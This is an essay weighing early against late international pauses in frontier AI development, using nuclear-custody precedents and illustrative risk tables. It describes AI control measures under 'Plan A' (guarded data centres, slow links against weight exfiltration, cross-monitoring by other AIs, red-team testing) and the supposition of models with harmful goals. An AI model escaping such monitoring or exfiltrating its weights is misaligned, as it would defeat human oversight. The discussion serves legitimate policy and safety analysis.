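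The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has some experience storing material in a host country. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for countries whose supply of reactor fuel fails for political reasons. The guaranteed supply is meant to reduce countries' need for their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US charity, offered $50 million for the reserve in 2006. The IAEA's board approved it in 2010, the site opened in 2017, and the first fuel arrived in 2019. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Kazakhstan signed an agreement that gives the IAEA legal protection there, and the board set in advance the conditions for releasing fuel.

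No country is known to have drawn on the low-enriched uranium reserve in Kazakhstan. That may be because the ordinary market works, so the lack of use is weak evidence about how the arrangement would hold up in a crisis. Kazakhstan would also have little reason to seize the fuel, because it has plenty of uranium and the fuel would need further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. A host would be far more tempted to seize a dangerous AI model.

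A closer equivalent of the fuel bank would hold a permitted model and guarantee access to it for countries that feared a cutoff. This would be much safer than sharing a dangerous one, and it might persuade some of them to join a pause. But the fuel bank received its first fuel 13 years after the first offer.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

The most ambitious precedent for international custody failed. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards. The US would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

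The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were then American, and agree on controls later. It also refused to give up the veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

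A US government that proposed custody of AI models today would probably face the same argument about who goes first. If it kept its best models until inspections were working, China would have to open its data centres to inspectors while the US still had the advantage. If it locked up its models first, it would give up its lead before it knew whether China was hiding anything. Zelikow and colleagues caution against copying nuclear arms control at all, partly because companies rather than governments control AI. They also note that the US and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the test ban of 1963.

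With encryption, two states could lock up their models in stages, both completing each stage on the same day, and each could recover its own models if the other stopped. The Baruch Plan had no equivalent, because the US could not have lent its bombs to an international authority in a form that nobody could use. But the stages would be unequal if one side had much better models, and the side that was behind might prefer to keep working until it had caught up, as the Soviet Union did.

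## Is a pause near the threshold less safe than an earlier one?

Every way of guarding a dangerous model has a cost or a gap. A pause that began before anyone had trained such a model would avoid most of these problems, at least on its first day. The argument that an earlier pause is safer has four premises:

1. Dangerous models still exist after a late pause begins.
2. Holding risk rises as those models become more capable.
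3. Nobody can remove that risk cheaply.
4. The benefits of waiting do not outweigh it.

Most of the dispute is about the benefits of waiting, but there are serious objections to the other three premises too.

### Objections about custody

Models built before an early pause may also become dangerous later. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that if a model's weights leaked widely, it would be hard to rule out that people would later make the model more dangerous with post-training enhancements. He therefore thought that training models even slightly bigger than those of 2023 added noticeably to the risk. If he is right, a pause counts as early only if it begins well below the danger level. But enhancements also make already-dangerous models more capable, so this is a reason to leave a wider margin rather than to wait.

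The second premise depends on how likely a model is to get into the wrong hands and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. A more capable model makes the catastrophe more likely. In the AI Futures Project's default forecast, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, in only two months. A covert project with few chips would need longer, but a thief who stole the expert-level model would have skipped most of the development work.

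However, security may improve while AI development continues. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make its highest standard achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a pause in 2029 might begin with much better protection than one in 2026. Suppose a weaker model has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year, and a theft has a 2 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. For a later model, suppose these chances are 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The yearly risk of catastrophe then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, even though theft is five times less likely. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, theft would have to be 25 times less likely.

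Developers can also improve security during an early pause. AI Futures Project warns that until they do, racing ahead could give China a very capable model soon after the US has one. The group suggests a country might end up with a larger lead if it slowed down while rushing to improve security.

The third premise is wrong for a model that nobody needs to use. A state could put the weights in a vault within weeks, and would then face little risk beyond the chance that someone had already copied them. But the main reason to wait for a stronger model is to use it for research, which a developer can't do if the model is locked away. Letting thousands of people use it would remove much of the protection. A compromise is to let a few hundred researchers use it inside a sealed network, but such a network takes years to build.

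### The case for waiting

Many people who would rather pause later want a *conditional pause*. Under this plan, governments or companies agree on tests in advance, and development stops when a model reaches a certain result, such as completing most of the steps needed to copy itself to new servers and keep running. Work resumes once the developer shows that it can control the danger.

The main argument for waiting is that stronger models may speed up safety research. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, safety researchers had only far weaker models to study, and much of their work was theory or small experiments. Some problems may appear only in capable models, and a model as good as a human researcher could run experiments day and night. AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, when going too fast is most dangerous and the available AI is most useful. It criticises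 fixed limits on computing power for research because most of the extra time they provide comes earlier, when models are weaker.

Waiting may also increase support for a pause. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says researchers were optimistic a few months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that a pause or slowdown looked fairly likely afterwards. People who disagree about the danger can still agree to stop if it appears. Karnofsky hoped a conditional pause would attract people who thought the risks were remote, people who thought safety research needed stronger models, and people who mainly wanted the US to stay ahead.

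Governments may also be able to pause only once, or only briefly. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted alone. This is longer than the present gap of four to eight months because Chinese companies rely partly on US models and methods. If the US paused for that year in 2027, it would have no lead left for a pause in 2029. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to accept another.

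A short pause may achieve little. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate, discusses an open letter that called for a six-month halt to giant AI experiments. The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a pause of that length. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, and that the pause would leave the world in much the same position or a worse one.

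Karnofsky would have had the whole world pause in 2023 if everyone had shared his views. He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he feared a partial one. A government might ban large training runs but allow progress in chips, algorithms and post-training enhancements. When the ban ended, developers could use all that progress at once, and AI might improve much faster than if nobody had paused. He thought that a US law with broad public support would probably be good even without an international agreement, but that executive orders the next president was likely to overturn would be bad. He discloses that he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, who is its president.

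Finally, a long early pause would delay any benefits of stronger models. Some people would die of diseases that those models might have helped to cure. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As a pause goes on, safety research reduces the danger from AI while other dangers add up, until further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away.

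### Plan A's choice to pause at expert level

Plan A includes both an early and a late pause. The US and China declare their computing power and temporarily stop all new training runs while they negotiate. They then resume training under joint supervision and raise the limit on capability together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they pause again and use vast numbers of copies of it to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

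The later pause counts as late under the definitions used here. The plan accepts a high level of danger and tries to contain it. Alexander says its safety case relies mainly on *control*, preventing an AI from doing harm even if it has harmful goals. The models run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves, AIs from other companies and countries monitor the models, and testers keep attacking the defences. The team doesn't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so it would stop before building one.

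The alternative is Plan S, which would shut down frontier development for much longer. The Plan A team finds Plan S more appealing if an agreement would be stable and stronger models would be too dangerous or help little with safety. It leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade, leading to another race. Under Plan A, researchers would have had several years of help from stronger models by then.

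The team doesn't consider the question settled. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better. A commenter suggests using a much longer pause to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo replies that raising everyone's intelligence that much would almost certainly take more than 30 years, far longer than he expects an agreement to last.

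Others doubt that expert-level AI would help as much as the plan needs. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. A developer can check a faster training method by timing it, but nobody has a comparable test of whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable model. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off from building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to accept that conclusion. Still, he thinks Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

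According to 80,000 Hours, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But a long stop at expert level would mean guarding very dangerous models throughout. Kokotajlo himself doubts that people in the real world will solve these problems in time. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the people who wrote the plan each give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

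### The case for pausing at once

Supporters of an immediate pause argue that researchers already have plenty to study. Karnofsky thought people could learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, and those of late 2026 are far stronger. More capable models would help with some safety work, such as writing code for experiments. The question is how much of the remaining work depends on such models and how much on new ideas.

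Support for a pause could also fall. Barnett expects people, businesses and armed forces to become more dependent on AI, which would make stopping more disruptive. AI companies would have more money for lobbying and could use their own models to influence public opinion. An expert-level model would be extremely profitable, so its owner would have the strongest reason to continue just when a late pause was due to begin.

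A government that plans to pause later might never do so. AI Futures Project warns that the government could change its mind, or that models could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone accepted that they had reached the agreed one. The group also lists practice and precedent as reasons to start earlier. Officials who had already run a pause would know how to measure capabilities and audit companies.

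Critics answer that a bad experience could make people less willing to pause again, as lockdowns may have done during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because a halt to AI training wouldn't keep anyone at home, though it would cost chip makers and investors a lot of money. OpenAI's first pause in 2026 didn't stop it from ordering a wider one in September, but a company can restart its own work much more easily than two governments can renegotiate a treaty.

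Waiting for proof of danger is less reasonable because the proof may not arrive in time. Barnett argues that nobody knows what abilities a model will have before its developer trains it, and that some abilities are hard to measure even afterwards. Governments may therefore recognize the last safe moment to stop only after it has passed. For this reason, he recommends that governments start tracking chips and following the progress of models now, so that they can still stop later, but he isn't calling for an immediate halt.

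### Stopping distance

Like a car, a pause has a *stopping distance*, the months between the decision to pause and the halt taking effect. During that time, companies finish training runs and start others.

A company can wait until closest to the threshold because it can pause fastest. OpenAI stopped some of its inference immediately after discovering the Hugging Face attack. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could also impose a pause on its companies with little setup time, and the June 2026 order against Fable 5 took effect the same day. However, that order withdrew a finished product and left Anthropic free to train new models.

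An international pause takes longer to set up because governments have to negotiate, find the chips and agree on inspections. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. Countries that couldn't wait that long might have to switch off most of their chips.

Governments also don't know how far away the danger is. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model is equally likely to appear at any time between 12 and 36 months from now. The table gives the chance that the model already exists when the pause takes effect.

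| When governments decide | 3-month stopping distance | 18-month stopping distance | 30-month stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| In 6 months | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| In 12 months | 13% | 75% | 100% |
| In 18 months | 38% | 100% | 100% |

With an 18-month stopping distance, governments would have had to decide six months ago to be sure of an early pause. If they could reduce that to three months, they could safely wait another nine months. Preparing to stop faster is therefore useful even to people who oppose stopping now.

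Faster AI research would make the problem worse. If models started improving twice as quickly, a dangerous one would arrive in half the time, but diplomats would probably need as long as before to negotiate.

To be safe, a conditional pause would also have to be an early one. If stopping takes 18 months and later enhancements could add another six months' worth of progress, the tests have to trigger a halt two years before the expected danger. Supporters of the pause couldn't count on much evidence of danger by then, but if they set the trigger later to get better evidence, they risk stopping too late.

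Agreeing on a date could shorten the delay. A contributor to *Pausing AI ASAP*, an online discussion, argues that a promise to pause "as soon as possible" lets everyone move slowly without obviously breaking it. Anthropic could instead promise to stop all frontier training by a particular day if OpenAI did the same. Anyone could then see whether the companies had kept their word.

### Comparing the holding risks

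Let *h* be the holding risk per year and *T* the length of the pause in years. If *h* stays constant, the chance that an existing model leads to catastrophe at some point during the pause is

1 − e<sup>−*hT*</sup>

where e is about 2.718. All the inputs in this comparison are illustrative. An early pause has weaker models, so its yearly risk is lower, but researchers need longer to finish their work.

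| | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly holding risk (*h*) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Length (*T*) | 10 years | 4 years |
| Holding risk over the whole pause | 4.9% | 18% |

A late pause has a lower holding risk than an early one only if the work is shortened by a larger factor than the yearly risk is increased. Here the yearly risk is ten times higher, but the late pause is only 2.5 times shorter, lasting four years instead of ten. It would have to last less than one year to have the lower holding risk.

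But a pause can fail in other ways. It may collapse before the work is finished, and some risk remains even if it ends as planned. Let *H* be the holding risk over the whole pause, *c* the chance of collapse, *B* the risk of catastrophe after a collapse, and *F* the risk after a planned ending. The total risk is

*H* + (1 − *H*) × [*cB* + (1 − *c*)*F*]

For simplicity, this counts the holding risk for the full planned length even if the pause collapses sooner.

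According to Friedman, the Plan A team puts the chance that its agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. That is equivalent to a constant rate of 6.5 per cent a year, which gives a 23 per cent chance over four years. If *B* is 40 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent for both pauses, the total risk is 28 per cent for the early pause and 32 per cent for the late one. The gap has shrunk from 13 percentage points to four because a ten-year pause has more time to collapse.

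### What would reverse the result

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Early pause | Late pause | Safer pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 28% | 32% | Early |
| Neither pause can collapse | 14% | 26% | Early |
| The late pause also takes 10 years | 28% | 54% | Early |
| The late pause's holding risk is 3% a year | 28% | 26% | Late |
| The late pause takes 3 years | 28% | 27% | Late |
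| The early pause is 12% likely to collapse each year | 34% | 32% | Late |
| The risk after a collapse is 60% for both | 37% | 36% | Late |
| The risk after a planned ending is 20% for the early pause | 33% | 32% | Late |

Fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The late pause is safer if developers guard their models better than expected or if stronger models speed up the research a little more. It is also safer if an early pause attracts less political support or leaves researchers with less reliable safety methods. The early pause is much safer if the agreement is stable or if stronger models don't speed up the research.

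The table assumes that both pauses begin on time, which favours the late pause. If there is a 25 per cent chance that governments fail to stop in time for the late pause, and the risk is then the same as after a collapse, the late pause's total risk rises from 32 to 34 per cent with the original inputs. The early pause also becomes safer in four of the five rows where the late pause had been safer.

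An early pause may be less likely to happen than a late one. Suppose that governments have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause now and a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to one later, and that the risk without any pause is 40 per cent. If they wait until later to try, the risk is 36 per cent. If they try now and then again later if necessary, it is 35 per cent. This advantage disappears if a failed attempt lowers the chance of a later agreement from 50 to about 40 per cent. Trying early is therefore a mistake only if failure makes a later agreement considerably less likely, and there is little evidence about whether it would.

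The model also leaves out combinations of earlier and later pauses. Karnofsky described a sequence of pauses that might last for decades, with a small increase in capability between pauses. Governments could use the first pause to build secure facilities and test inspections, then allow somewhat stronger models when these were ready. They would get some of the benefits of waiting without having to set up security from scratch when a dangerous model already existed.

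### The choice in late 2026

A pause in late 2026 would have been late for cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in that area. It would probably have been early for biology and AI research, where no leading developer had said its models had crossed an equivalent threshold. Governments would have had to guard the existing cyber models, but they could still have prevented developers from adding other catastrophic abilities.

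The holding risks of different dangers roughly add up when they are small. Suppose the cyber risk were 1.5 per cent a year and all other risks together were 0.5 per cent a year. An eight-year pause would then have a holding risk of 15 per cent. But if defenders repaired enough software to halve the yearly cyber risk every two years, the holding risk for the whole pause would be 7.7 per cent. Crossing a cyber threshold before a pause makes the pause more dangerous, but less so than crossing a threshold in a field where defenders can't catch up.

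Waiting carries its own holding risk, because developers keep increasingly capable models in the meantime. If that risk averaged 4 per cent a year over two more years of development, it would total 7.7 per cent before the late pause began, as much as for the whole eight-year pause. Four years of late pause at 6 per cent a year would bring the total to 27 per cent. If the risk averaged 1 per cent a year while governments waited and 2 per cent a year during the pause, the total would be 9.5 per cent, which faster safety research might justify.

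In a post published before OpenAI's declaration about Astra, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about pausing immediately. Some thought a sharp slowdown right away would clearly be good on average, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately to learn how to run a stricter one. They were confident that governments should slow development sharply once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median estimates for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030.

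Those dates leave little time to negotiate. An international pause that took 18 months to arrange, starting in December 2026, would begin in June 2028, after the earliest of the group's median estimates. A US pause could begin much sooner, but the group expects it to gain only about a year before China catches up. If the earliest estimate is right, governments that want an international pause before that milestone need to start negotiating before another threshold is crossed.
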